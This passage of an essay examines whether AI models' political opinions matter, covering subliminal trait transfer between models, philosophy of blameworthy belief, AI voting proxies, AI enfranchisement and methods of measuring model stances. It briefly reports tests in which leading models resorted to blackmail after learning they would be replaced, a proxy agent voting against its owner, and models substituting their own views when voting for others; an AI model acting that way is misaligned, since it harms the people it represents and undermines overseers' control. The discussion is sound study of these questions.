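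If political leanings spread like this, a company could delete every political sentence from one model's output, train a new model on what remained, and still pass on the leaning. In the two equations, b would be smaller, because new models would get more of their opinions from old models and fewer from people.

However, the effect may be fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small add-on to the student model, using a common method called LoRA that takes less computation, but not when they retrained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a student named wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50% with the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt. A post on the forum LessWrong, cited in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), replies that the effect appears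 with add-ons of every size, given enough data and the right training settings. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the transfer is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model, though newer research has also found it between different ones. A liking for wolves is very different from a view on immigration, so it would be premature to conclude that political opinions spread this way.

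### Influence towards the truth

Influence is not harmful in itself. A person who changes her mind because of accurate information is better off, and if chatbots persuade people that vaccines do not cause autism, it is good that so many people get the same answer.

That seems right, but it is a reason to welcome some AI influence, not to think that AI opinions don't matter. MacAskill and Davidson claim only that AI character is "a big deal either way". Agreement also isn't a sign of truth. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) found less polarisation in a network that mixed people with AIs (a final score of 0.20) than in one of people alone (0.45). The researchers ran each network only once, so the difference may be chance. Even if it is real, the mixed group could have agreed on something false.

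A source that everyone shares also has to be very accurate to do better than many mediocre ones. Suppose 101 people vote on a factual question, and each follows a different adviser who is right 60% of the time. If the advisers' errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If all 101 follow one chatbot, it has to be right about 98% of the time for the majority to do as well. This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem. The advantage of separate advisers shrinks if they tend to make the same mistakes.

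Hedden and Raghavan have a good reply, which is that one system can combine the information in many separate ones. They simulated employers choosing among 1,000 job candidates. Employers who shared one ordinary algorithm hired worse candidates than employers who each had their own, but employers who shared the average of all the separate algorithms did best. A chatbot trained on the writing of millions of people might resemble that average, although later training or a system prompt can make it less like one. Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether such pooling is practical.

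Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the worry that a shared adviser will stop people from discovering that it is wrong. Suppose rent control happens to do badly in the first few cities that try it, and every other city then gets the same advice against it. Nobody tries it again, so nobody finds out whether those first cities were unlucky. They prove a version of this for people who repeatedly choose whichever of two options has done better so far. Over a long enough period, one group that shares all its information is more likely to miss the better option than several groups that learn separately. They add that a few people who ignore the recommendation may be enough to prevent this.

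Moral questions are harder still, because there is no agreed test for the right answer. Whether the death penalty deters murder is a factual question, so a chatbot that gives people a more accurate view of the evidence helps them whatever side they are on. But if a chatbot moved millions of people towards one answer on whether a murderer deserves to die, those who held the other would have no reason to accept that the shift was towards the truth.

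## The case that they matter even if nobody hears them

Suppose a company trains a model that consistently favours torturing prisoners, then leaves it on a server where nobody talks to it, so it influences no voters or later models. Someone could still object that its opinion is wrong in itself, as many people think secret hatred is, or that it is a warning sign of what the model would do if the company gave it power. These objections are separate, because a bad opinion could be a warning sign even in a system that nobody would think of blaming.

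### Whether a belief can be wrong in itself

The English mathematician William Clifford, in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), describes a shipowner who is about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship. He suspects that it is unsafe, but repairs would be expensive. He reminds himself that it has survived many storms, trusts in Providence, and comes to believe sincerely that it is sound. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths because he came to his belief by stifling his doubts. Clifford thinks the owner would have been just as guilty, only "not found out", if the ship had arrived safely.

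Clifford blames the owner for believing in the ship as well as for sending her. He partly accepts the objection that only sending her was wrong, since even a man who is certain of his ship can have her inspected. But he thinks the belief and the act can't be fully separated, because someone who is already convinced cannot investigate fairly. He also denies that any belief is private. A villager who seldom speaks in the alehouse may still help to keep a superstition alive, and a belief that leads to no action today is "stored up for the guidance of the future".

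Clifford's argument gives less support than it seems to for the view that an unheard model's opinions matter. He condemns careless belief largely because it affects the believer's later conduct, his neighbours, and his habit of testing what he is told. A model on an unused server has no neighbours and forms no habits. Clifford also judges people by how they came to a belief, and the model did not stifle any doubts, as his shipowner did. The company is more like the shipowner. If its managers suspect that their model favours cruelty and avoid testing it because a delay would be expensive, Clifford would condemn them even if the model never harmed anyone.

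The philosopher Robert Adams, in *Involuntary Sins* (1985), argues that people can be to blame for an attitude even if they did nothing wrong to acquire it. Nobody can stop being ungrateful just by deciding to, but we blame people for ingratitude anyway. A common explanation is that they must have let the attitude develop through earlier choices. Adams thinks this explanation is circular. Perhaps a man became ungrateful by treating his benefactor badly, but he treated her badly because he was already ungrateful. Perhaps he should have noticed the problem sooner, but he missed it because he cared more about thinking well of himself than about the truth, and he didn't choose that fault either.

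Adams's most useful example for AI is an officer raised from childhood in the Hitler Youth who does not understand that he has duties to noncombatants as human beings. Another philosopher, Alan Donagan, had suggested that such a man might not be culpable for his ignorance. Adams disagrees, because he thinks it is reprehensible to hold such beliefs even with no opportunity to act on them. The officer's upbringing gives him a claim to mercy, but it does not free him from blame. By the same reasoning, if a model can be at fault at all, the fact that its developer trained it to hold its opinions would not excuse it.

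Adams tentatively suggests that we are responsible for a state of mind about something when it responds to information rich enough for a fairly adequate moral understanding of that thing. This excludes simple hunger and many attitudes of young children. By this standard, the officer is responsible for his beliefs because he knows that noncombatants are human beings, even if nobody ever told him that they have rights. A language model's training text describes human suffering at greater length than anyone could read in a lifetime, so a lack of information would be a poor excuse. It is much less clear that the model has states of mind, or that it responds to the suffering and not just to patterns in the descriptions.

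The model's reason for holding the opinion also matters. Adams says that even if capital punishment were right, it would be reprehensible to want to become an executioner in order to inflict violence. So a model that favours the death penalty because it calculates that executions deter murder need not have a bad attitude, but one that favours it because criminals would suffer might. Both models could get the same score on a test of their political stances.

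Angela Smith argues in *Responsibility for Attitudes* (2005) and *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012) that a person is responsible for an attitude if it reflects her own judgement about what counts as a reason, so that it makes sense to ask her to justify it. It makes sense to ask a woman to justify distrusting her neighbours, but not to justify being short. The person need not have thought about her reasons consciously, and what she says about them may be wrong. In one of Smith's examples, a person consciously holds egalitarian views but still takes someone's race as a reason not to hire them. It makes sense to demand that the person with this reaction justify it, whatever she says she believes.

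A chatbot can give reasons for almost any opinion on request, but it may make them up afterwards, just as it may choose the object in a game of twenty questions only at the end. A better test of judgement is whether the opinion depends on the reasons. If a model opposes rent control because it expects the policy to reduce house-building, strong evidence that building continues should move it more than a user who merely insists that it is wrong. If both move it equally, it is hard to say the model has made a judgement.

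Smith was replying to David Shoemaker, who thinks some attitudes reflect on a person even though she has no reasons for them. His example is a mother who can't stop caring about her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. If Shoemaker is right, a model's leaning might reflect badly on the model even if no argument could change that leaning. Smith answers that the mother does have reasons, which come from the history she shares with her son. Smith admits she sees no rational way to settle her disagreement with Shoemaker about such cases.

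### Beliefs that wrong a particular person

In *Doxastic Wronging*, Basu and Schroeder (2018) argue that we can wrong people just by what we believe about them. Such a belief wrongs someone as a broken promise does, which makes it different from a cruel belief about people in general. In their main example, a man with a long history of alcohol problems has been sober for eight months. He resists the temptation to drink at a reception, but a guest spills wine on his sleeve. When he gets home, his wife smells the wine, and he can see in her eyes that she thinks he has been drinking.

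He feels hurt, and Basu and Schroeder take this as a sign that she has wronged him. To work out what the wrong is, they consider what she could apologise for. He would not be satisfied if she apologised only for not asking more questions, or only for letting her belief show, while still believing that he had been drinking. They conclude that the wrong lies in the belief itself. They say the same about racism, since someone who crosses the street to avoid a Black man cannot sincerely apologise to him while still believing that he is dangerous.

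One difficulty is that the wife has some evidence that her husband has been drinking. Basu and Schroeder reply that moral considerations affect what it is reasonable to believe. Because so much in the marriage depends on whether he has been drinking, she needs stronger evidence than she would to conclude that he had gone back to biting his nails. On their view, a belief that wrongs someone is always unjustified, so nobody has to choose between being fair to a person and believing what the evidence supports.

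In *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, Enoch and Spectre accept that such cases feel like wrongs but argue that Basu and Schroeder cannot explain them. Suppose the wife never quite believes that her husband has been drinking, but goes from 10% to 80% confident that he has. He would be hurt in much the same way. But becoming more confident seems the right response to the smell of wine, and it is hard to see how the importance of the marriage could make it unreasonable.

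A defender could say instead that morality sometimes requires people to believe against the evidence. Enoch and Spectre grant that this view seems to cover the case of rising confidence, but they think it fails for other reasons. The wife would have to think that the evidence clearly shows her husband has been drinking but that she refuses to believe it on moral grounds, and it is doubtful that anyone can coherently think this. The view could also undermine itself, because if believing it had bad political effects, it might imply that people should not believe it. Enoch and Spectre conclude that beliefs wrong people only because of something else, such as a failure to hear the husband's explanation. *Doxastic Morality* (2018) is also sceptical that moral rules apply directly to beliefs, though it treats the concerns behind the idea as genuine insights.

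The argument about confidence is the strongest of these, especially for language models. A model's opinion is a tendency across many answers and usually comes in degrees, so an account that covers only outright belief would miss much of what people worry about. But Enoch and Spectre do not show that all attitudes are innocent, and they allow that the racist attitude behind a belief may wrong someone. Adams would say that the belief and the attitude cannot be separated so neatly, because believing that certain people lack rights is part of holding them in contempt.

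Even if Basu and Schroeder are right, their argument covers few of a chatbot's political opinions. A model that favours higher tariffs need not believe anything about a particular person. The argument would apply better to a model that infers from an applicant's name that he is likely to steal. He could complain without having a prior relationship with the model, just as the man whom a stranger avoids on the street could complain about the stranger. The wife's belief, by contrast, hurts her husband partly because they are married, and few chatbots have a relationship with a user in which the trust expected between spouses makes sense.

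### Whether a model can be at fault

These accounts all assume that somebody holds the belief. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein ask whether language models have internal states that represent the world and stable dispositions to act in ways that beliefs and desires would explain. They argue that models meet important conditions in several philosophical theories of representation, but find the evidence about action inconclusive. Someone who holds the role-play view of chatbots could agree that a model represents the world and still deny that it believes what its character says.

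A system might also have beliefs and goals without being a moral agent. A chess program tracks the board and pursues a win, but nobody reproaches it for being ruthless. The missing requirement may be consciousness, though the accounts above don't require people to be aware of an attitude to be responsible for it. Adams blames people for anger they don't know they have, and Smith counts reasons a person has never reflected on. But all their examples are people, who are conscious even when unaware of a particular attitude.

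Basu and Schroeder discuss a tornado that destroys one house and leaves the rest of the street untouched. The owner may feel wronged, but she is mistaken, because a tornado has no control over its path. Someone who thinks a model without consciousness is like the tornado will say that its opinions are never morally wrong. Someone who thinks that responding to reasons is enough for a model's opinions to be morally wrong will find the comparison unfair, because a tornado can't respond to reasons.

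Unlike tornados, current models respond to arguments to some extent. But it is unclear whether they do so because they understand the reasons, and nobody has shown that they care about anything. If they are not moral agents, their opinions are probably not morally wrong in themselves. People could still call a model's support for torture false or repugnant, but they would be judging it as they judge a sentence in a book.

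### What an opinion reveals about conduct

A model's opinions could be a reason not to give it power even if it is not a moral agent, just as a crack in a bridge can be a reason to close it even though nobody blames the bridge. Suppose that, in conversation, a model consistently favours harsh treatment of prisoners. The training that produced those answers will also influence what it does in other settings, so it will probably favour harsh treatment when it advises a parole board. CivAI's argument about models that make decisions depends on this inference.

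The weak step is inferring what a model will do from what it says. Smith's example of an egalitarian who discriminates when hiring shows that even a sincere person's words and actions can differ. A model may be inconsistent for other reasons too. Its developer may have trained it carefully on questions about prisoners but never on parole files, and a file full of case numbers may bring out a different character from the one that chats with users.

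In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), Shen, Clark and Mitra tested this step directly. They asked language models how far they agreed with various values, then had them choose between an action that expressed a value and one that went against it. Across about 14,800 actions, covering 11 social topics and 12 cultures, the models' choices often failed to match their stated values, and the size of the mismatch varied between models and situations. This is a reason for caution about opinion surveys of AI. But the models only chose between written descriptions, so the study does not show what they would do with real tools and real consequences, and newer models may be more consistent.

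CivAI also points to tests in which many leading models resorted to blackmail in certain situations after learning they would be replaced. A chatbot would very likely condemn blackmail if a user asked about it, so anyone who relied on that answer would have missed the danger.

We may therefore learn more from an alarming opinion than from a reassuring one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 out of 1,000 models would treat people cruelly if they had power. Developers train all of them to condemn cruelty, and this works on 95% of the cruel models and 99% of the others. Of the 982 models that then condemn cruelty, 190 are cruel, or 19%, which is barely below the original 20%. The other 18 models speak in favour of cruelty, and 10 of them, or 56%, are cruel. In general, an opinion is evidence of how a model would behave only to the extent that models that would behave differently also answer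 differently.

This reasoning assumes that a model behaves consistently, and it may not. If a model's view of prisoners depends on the role someone gives it, the view it expresses in a chat is poor evidence of how it would advise a parole board. But the inconsistency is also a reason not to rely on its advice, as CivAI argues. The board would learn more by giving the model old case files and changing one irrelevant detail at a time, such as the prisoner's name, to see whether its recommendations change.

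## The case for giving AI opinions a voice or a vote, and the case against

Suppose the city voting on a loan for school repairs wants to use AI opinions. The council could ask a model whether the loan is fair to future taxpayers and treat the answer as advice. A resident could authorise a model to cast her vote. Or the city could add the model to the electoral roll, giving it a vote of its own. A reason to listen to an AI may not be a reason to let it vote, though people often discuss these proposals as if they were one. Something with no rights can still give good advice, and citizens don't lose their votes for poor judgement.

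### Taking moral advice from an AI

Few people would object to asking a model what the loan will cost, but whether the loan is fair is a moral question, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone should settle moral questions by taking someone else's word. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but has begun to see that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it.

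Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but thinks she lacks moral understanding. To have it, she would need to grasp the reasons well enough to explain in her own words why eating meat is wrong and to judge similar cases correctly. Hills thinks acting well requires this understanding, so Eleanor should usually ask for her friend's reasons and weigh them herself.

Paulina Sliwa replied in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) that people often rely on others' moral judgement and are right to, for instance when they suspect that self-interest is distorting their own. In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch imagines a man who tends to support his country's wars when they begin and regret it later, and whose friend usually judges them correctly from the start. Enoch argues that the man should defer to his friend about the next war, because relying on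 his own judgement carries a higher risk of supporting unjust killing.

Enoch's example works because the friend has a track record. A person could try to build one for a chatbot by writing down its moral verdicts and checking them a year later against his own considered views. But if he talks to the chatbot during that year, it may shift his views toward its own, which would raise its score without improving its judgement. Asking several chatbots helps less than it seems to, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

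People can have good reason to listen to an AI on moral questions, but they don't yet have much reason to defer to it. If a model produces the argument that future taxpayers will also use the schools repaired with a loan, the council can assess that argument as easily as if a councillor had made it. The council would then be relying on the argument, and the model's support for the loan would add very little.

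People may defer to an AI's moral opinions anyway. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with The Ethicist, the New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. About 900 Americans rated advice on 50 of the column's dilemmas and, on average, found the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The ratings measure readers' impressions, which may depend on the advice's tone and length as well as on whether it is right. They suggest that if a council published an AI's moral opinion, the public would be receptive to it, whether or not the opinion was sound.

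### Letting an AI vote for a person

The physicist César Hidalgo has proposed giving every citizen a personal bot. Lechterman explains in *The Perfect Politician* that citizens would train these bots by answering surveys and sharing data, and the bots would then negotiate legislation with one another, with fewer human politicians or none. Hidalgo objects that a vote for a candidate reveals very little about what a person wants. Someone who likes a party's tax policy but dislikes its housing policy can only accept or reject both.

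AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) describes an AI that would vote on a person's behalf, having learned her views from her voting history and their conversations. On a new question, it would estimate her answer, vote if it was confident, and ask her if it was not. It could also practise by guessing her view on real or invented questions and letting her correct it, which would show how often it needed to ask her. Ballots could then have hundreds of items, and people without the time to study them would still have a say.

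Hidalgo has helped test how well models can predict people's choices. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes the experiment, in which 267 Brazilians chose between pairs of policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. The researchers trained six models on the choices and demographic details of half the participants, then had the models predict the other half's choices. The best model was right 77% of the time and the next three about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. All six were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for graduates than for everyone else.

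These predictions were good enough to improve an estimate of the whole group's preferences from a small sample. But a proxy with a 23% error rate casts nearly one vote in four against the wishes of the person it represents. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) quotes other researchers as saying that the work "stops far short" of creating real digital twins for political representation.

A proxy that had talked with its owner might do better than one given only her age, education and politics. At Stanford, about thirty students each trained an agent through conversation, using a small, cheap Claude model. According to *Training AI to Govern for Us*, the instructors' account of the class, the agents matched their students' votes on ten shareholder proposals 62% of the time. Two agents matched all ten. One of their students had asked her agent which questions it expected her to find hardest, and the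 other had told his agent to argue with him. When the agents later met in a simulated legislature, one voted against its student's preferences on every proposal and gave no clear reason. These results come from one class using a small model, and better tools may well improve on them.

The deeper difficulty is that people have no view on many questions, and a proxy that votes for them anyway may follow its own leaning. Suppose 100,000 residents use the same proxy to vote on the school loan. Of the 60,000 who have an opinion, 31,000 oppose the loan and 29,000 support it. The other 40,000 have never thought about it. The proxy leans slightly towards borrowing, so it votes yes for 22,000 of them and no for 18,000. The loan passes by 51,000 votes to 49,000, although most people with an opinion opposed it.

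The obvious remedy is for the proxy to ask or abstain when it doesn't know, but current models are poor at noticing when they don't know. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models people's rankings of items, then asked questions that the rankings could not settle. The models usually answered anyway. When they had to say which of two bundles someone would prefer, they almost always chose the one with the person's favourite item, even if it held one item and the other held twenty. They seldom mentioned that this was an assumption. Offering "not enough information" as an option helped, but one model then chose it even when the answer was clear. The tasks were abstract and not political, but a proxy would also need to recognise when the preferences it knows don't settle a question.

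Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, measured how far a model's own politics can influence the votes it casts for other people. They invented 100 American voters and had models vote for them in two roles. As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how each outcome would affect the person's welfare and voted accordingly. On policies that divide experts, such as immigration levels, GPT-4o's votes matched its own default position 63% of the time as a delegate and 83% as a trustee that gave most weight to long-term welfare. Across all four models in the study, agreement with the model's default position rose from 19% to 62% when the voter was a Republican and fell from 92% to 86% when the voter was a Democrat.

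The models might be right about what was good for these voters. On questions where experts mostly agree, such as vaccination, the trustee votes moved towards the experts' position. But there is no comparable check for immigration levels, and because the voters were fictional, nobody could ask whether they would have accepted the trustee's choice.

It is also hard to predict how a proxy will vote when it doesn't know what the person it represents wants. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), two models with no instructions about whom to represent voted for all but four of 47 proposals. Their votes were closest to those of the centre-left and liberal groups, but this could reflect a general tendency to approve proposals. In a German test, *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a model chose the far-right AfD for 29% of voters, although only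 15% reported voting for it.

Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built a public website, Habermolt, where AI agents interview people and debate on their behalf. *Habermolt* (2026) states that the agents "do not hold perspectives of their own". But in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys warn that an agent nobody corrects comes to reflect the company that built its model. They emailed users about the position each was most likely to dispute, and found that getting people to come back was at least as hard as representing them. The interview can also change the view it is meant to record. A parent will lean towards banning social media for under-15s if the agent asks about children's mental health, but against a ban if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

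People form their political views partly by arguing with one another, which is an objection to even a perfectly accurate proxy. Lechterman thinks Hidalgo's proposal neglects this, and AI Frontiers concedes that citizens who leave the arguing to machines may lose the ability to govern themselves. The objection is weaker when a busy person would otherwise have no say. A proxy that votes only on questions its owner has clearly answered seems defensible, but it would leave most of those hundreds of ballot items blank.

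### Counting an AI as a voter

An AI's own opinion is a source of error when it acts as a proxy, but the purpose of its having its own vote would be to express that opinion. A common argument for giving someone a vote is that the decision affects them. Robert Goodin develops this argument in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). A democracy cannot decide by vote who its voters are, because it would first have to know who may vote on that question. Goodin proposes including everyone whose interests the decision might affect. Because it is hard to know in advance who that is, he concludes that, in principle, nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything.

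If AIs have interests, it is difficult to see how this principle could leave them out, because governments may decide whether companies can delete models or retrain them to hold different values. But Goodin's "might" covers uncertainty about what a decision will do, whereas with AI it is uncertain whether there are any interests to affect. An election can determine whether a bridge is torn down, but that doesn't give the bridge a claim to a vote, because it has no interests.

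AIs may have moral status, which is a reason for caution, but giving them a vote is only one way to be cautious. Children have interests but no vote, and adults speak for them. AI Frontiers suggests that AI proxies could represent children, animals and future generations in the same way, and a human guardian could also speak for AIs. The guardian would protect a model's interest in not being deleted, but would give no weight to its opinions on policies such as rent control.

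Another argument for letting AIs vote is that they would choose well. Lechterman considers an extreme version, an "algocrat" that has read everything and governs by its own judgement about justice. He argues that anyone who values democracy only for its results would have to accept such a ruler if it governed better. Others value democracy because it treats people as equals, or because citizens who make their own laws can see their society as their own work. Lechterman doubts that equality rules out the algocrat, since it would not live among people as a social superior, and he is unsure how much weight the second reason carries. The argument does not support giving an AI one vote, because one wise vote among 10 million would change almost nothing, and an AI with such good reasons could publish them instead.

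However, an AI could get more than one vote by being copied. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that many moral practices rest on assumptions about human nature that need not hold for digital minds. "One person, one vote" assumes that nobody can manufacture voters. A human voter takes 18 years to raise and may reject her parents' politics, but a company can copy a model as often as its computers allow, and every copy starts with the same opinions.

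If a country with 10 million human voters also gave each running copy of a model a vote, whoever ran 10,000,001 copies would hold a majority and could win every election without persuading anyone. In practice, far fewer would be enough. If the humans split 5,050,000 to 4,950,000, 100,001 copies voting with the smaller side would reverse the result.

Something similar has already happened with companies. Newark, Delaware, used to let companies that owned property vote in its referendums. In 2018 one property manager voted 31 times, once for each company he controlled, and the city then changed its rules.

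There are several ways to prevent this, and each has a drawback. The country could give each model one vote to share among all its copies, so that ten million copies would have no more power than one. But a developer could release a thousand slightly different models, and an official would have to decide how different two models must be to count as two voters. Copies that had been diverging for years would also still have to share one vote, a rule few people would accept for siblings in a large family.

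Election rules could cap the share of votes that AIs hold. A cap of 1% would allow about 101,000 AI votes alongside 10 million human ones, which is still enough to reverse the close election above. The cap would also make AIs second-class voters, which is awkward if the reason for including them was that their interests matter equally. Another option is to give each AI a fraction of a vote, in proportion to the chance that it has moral status, but someone could still win a majority by making more copies. If that chance were 5%, they would need twenty times as many copies as they would if each AI had a full vote.

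Limiting the number of copies would work better, but whoever issued the licences would control the size of the electorate. A waiting period like the one for children would only delay the problem, because all the copies a company made today would become eligible to vote on the same day. None of these measures would stop a developer from training a model to hold particular opinions, so even a single AI vote might amount to a second vote for the company.

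Refusing AIs the vote avoids all this, but if they ever come to have interests like ours, a large population would live permanently under laws it had no part in making. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, allow that some digital minds might have a basis for political status, but think it would not always be right to apply human norms to them unchanged. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* argues that even their list is too conservative and too anthropomorphic. The difficulty of counting AI voters lends this criticism some support, because a model that runs as a million copies may be neither one person nor a million. For now, the case against an AI vote seems much stronger, since the danger from copying is clear and it is only possible that AIs will have interests like ours.

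### Occupying political space

The theologian Lukas Ohly thinks AI could damage politics even without a vote. *Can and Should Language Models Act Politically?* (Ohly 2024, in the journal Filozofia) relies on Hannah Arendt's account of political action. For Arendt, people act politically when they speak and decide together as free and different individuals, and in doing so begin something that nobody could have predicted. A vote in parliament on how to share out tax money is action in this sense, but processing the tax forms is not.

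Ohly argues that a language model cannot act in this way. Everything it writes results from its training data and program, so it begins nothing new. It also has no single self that could differ from other people, because the same model talks with many users at once and adapts to each. He adds that ChatGPT summarises opposing positions without endorsing any. This last claim is weak, because models can consistently favour one side while sounding balanced. The claim about causes is also disputable, because people's opinions have causes too. Ohly replies that a person is a distinct individual before her surroundings influence her, but this may not convince someone who doesn't already share Arendt's view.

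Ohly's warning does not depend on settling this question. Suppose a government replaces elections with an AI that always correctly predicts what citizens want. If the AI calculates that a voter will regret her choice in eight months and stops her from making it, Ohly says, it has destroyed her political freedom. The AI has prevented people from deciding, even though it has not itself decided anything in Arendt's sense. This is a good objection to proxies that override their owners. It is less persuasive against a proxy that its owner can correct or dismiss, because she chose to use it and can change that choice.

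### The law, and AI candidates and ministers

No country gives AI systems the right to vote. Legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties in law, would not by itself give them that right. Companies are legal persons that can own property and sue, but with rare exceptions, such as under the old rule in Newark, they cannot vote. Some American states have ruled out even personhood for AI. A 2022 Idaho law denies it to AI, animals and inanimate objects, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from recognising it for AI. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" that could be liable for damage. In 2020, however, the Parliament said that AI systems have no legal personality.

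So far, AI candidates have either relied on a human to stand for them or remained demonstrations. Lechterman mentions Alisa, a chatbot that challenged Vladimir Putin in 2018, and SAM, which developers in New Zealand built with similar ambitions. In Britain's 2024 general election, Steve Endacott stood as "AI Steve", promising to let an AI system and its users guide his positions, and won 179 votes. That year Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a qualified elector could hold the office, so Miller's own name stayed on the ballot, and he lost heavily.

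The idea is more popular than these results suggest. In a 2021 survey that Lechterman cites, 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons. Some supporters may have been motivated mainly by a low opinion of politicians.

Albania has gone furthest, at least in name. In September 2025, as Reuters and other agencies reported, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as a minister responsible for public procurement. Diella had previously helped citizens obtain documents on a government website. Rama said it would make public tenders free of corruption, and the opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. The decree that formed the government made Rama himself responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. In October he announced 83 more AI assistants, one for each member of parliament from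 his party.

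## Whether AI models have stable political opinions

A single answer about rent control can't show whether a model has an opinion, so researchers test models in several ways. They give models political questionnaires, force them to choose between two outcomes, have people of both parties rate the models' ordinary answers, or tell models what a user plans to do and check which plans they encourage. Each method misses something, and the same model can look quite different depending on the method.

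### Questionnaires

Researchers have probably used the Political Compass Test more often than any other questionnaire. It is a website with 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must agree or disagree with each one, strongly or not, with no neutral option. The site then places them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. The test is cheap to run and lets researchers compare a model with real politicians.

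Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 earlier papers that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten of those papers used prompts that pushed the model to pick one of the four options. When Röttger and colleagues gave the test to ten models without that push, half of them produced at most one usable answer. In a sample of 100 unusable answers, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides.

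Röttger and colleagues then applied increasing pressure, up to telling the model that if it did not choose an answer, the user would lose their job and the user's grandmother would die. Some models chose an answer when simply told to, while the two versions of GPT-4 hardly ever did. A researcher who reported only the forced answers would credit some models with positions they normally decline to take.

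Small changes in the wording of a prompt also changed the models' answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten such paraphrases, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements, and a model from the French company Mistral did so on 14. The paraphrases moved each model's overall position by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart. The results also changed when the models could answer in their own words.

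Even so, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten paraphrases, although the wording affected how far left they appeared. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test on similar grounds, citing earlier work by David Rozado in which models leaned the same way on many questionnaires.

Rozado himself thinks questionnaires are not enough, because they have their own biases and do not resemble ordinary use. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) also compared the models' vocabulary with that of Republicans and Democrats in Congress, looked at which political views their policy recommendations reflected, and measured how warmly they wrote about politicians of each party. All four measures suggested that most chatbots lean left. This agreement is better evidence than any one questionnaire, because a badly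 worded statement about markets could skew a questionnaire's results but would not make a model write more warmly about Democrats.

A political leaning that a model shows on general statements may still disappear when it judges an actual law. In *invisible coalition partner*, Barmettler gave 66 models the 75 questions of a Swiss voting-advice website and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. He also gave nine leading models 48 proposals that Switzerland had voted on. The models leaned left on the questionnaire, but on the real proposals they were centrist and tended to favour the status quo. Many people similarly want the state to do more about housing but oppose a particular housing bill. Some models' answers also depended heavily on the language of the question. GPT-5.4 was 98% consistent across the four national languages and Mistral's model only 50%, so a French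 speaker and a German speaker could easily get opposite advice from Mistral's model.

### Forced choices between outcomes

A year after Röttger and colleagues' paper, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues argued in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that models' choices are much more consistent than such contradictions suggest. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of events by answering only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the results, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent.

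If a model has coherent preferences, one should be able to give every event a score that predicts its choices. Mazeika and colleagues allowed for some inconsistency by treating the value of each event as a bell curve with an average μ and a spread σ. The probability that the model picks event x over event y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given number. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0, and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should pick x about 92% of the time.

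These scores predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Circular preferences, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% of sampled cases in the largest models. Most models gave similar scores to 150 proposals for American policy, such as abolishing the federal death penalty, and Mazeika and colleagues connect this similarity with earlier reports of a left-wing leaning. The method can also uncover preferences that a model might deny if asked directly. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives.

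Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that it is easy to find scores that fit a fixed list of choices. They think the real test is whether a preference carries over to new cases. If a model chooses a free press over faster trains, it should still choose the free press when the courts also protect journalists from retaliation. Ajayi and colleagues took 100 statements from the earlier study and had Claude write three weaker and three stronger variants of each, making a seven-step ladder. They compared every step with 30 other statements, 20 times each. As the ladder statement improves, a coherent model should never choose it less often.

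Across 16 model configurations, this held all the way up the ladder in an average of only 59.5% of cases. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder, they picked the higher one about 97% of the time, so they could tell which steps were better. Larger models were not reliably more coherent, contrary to Mazeika and colleagues' claim, though letting GPT-5.4 reason before answering helped at all three sizes tested.

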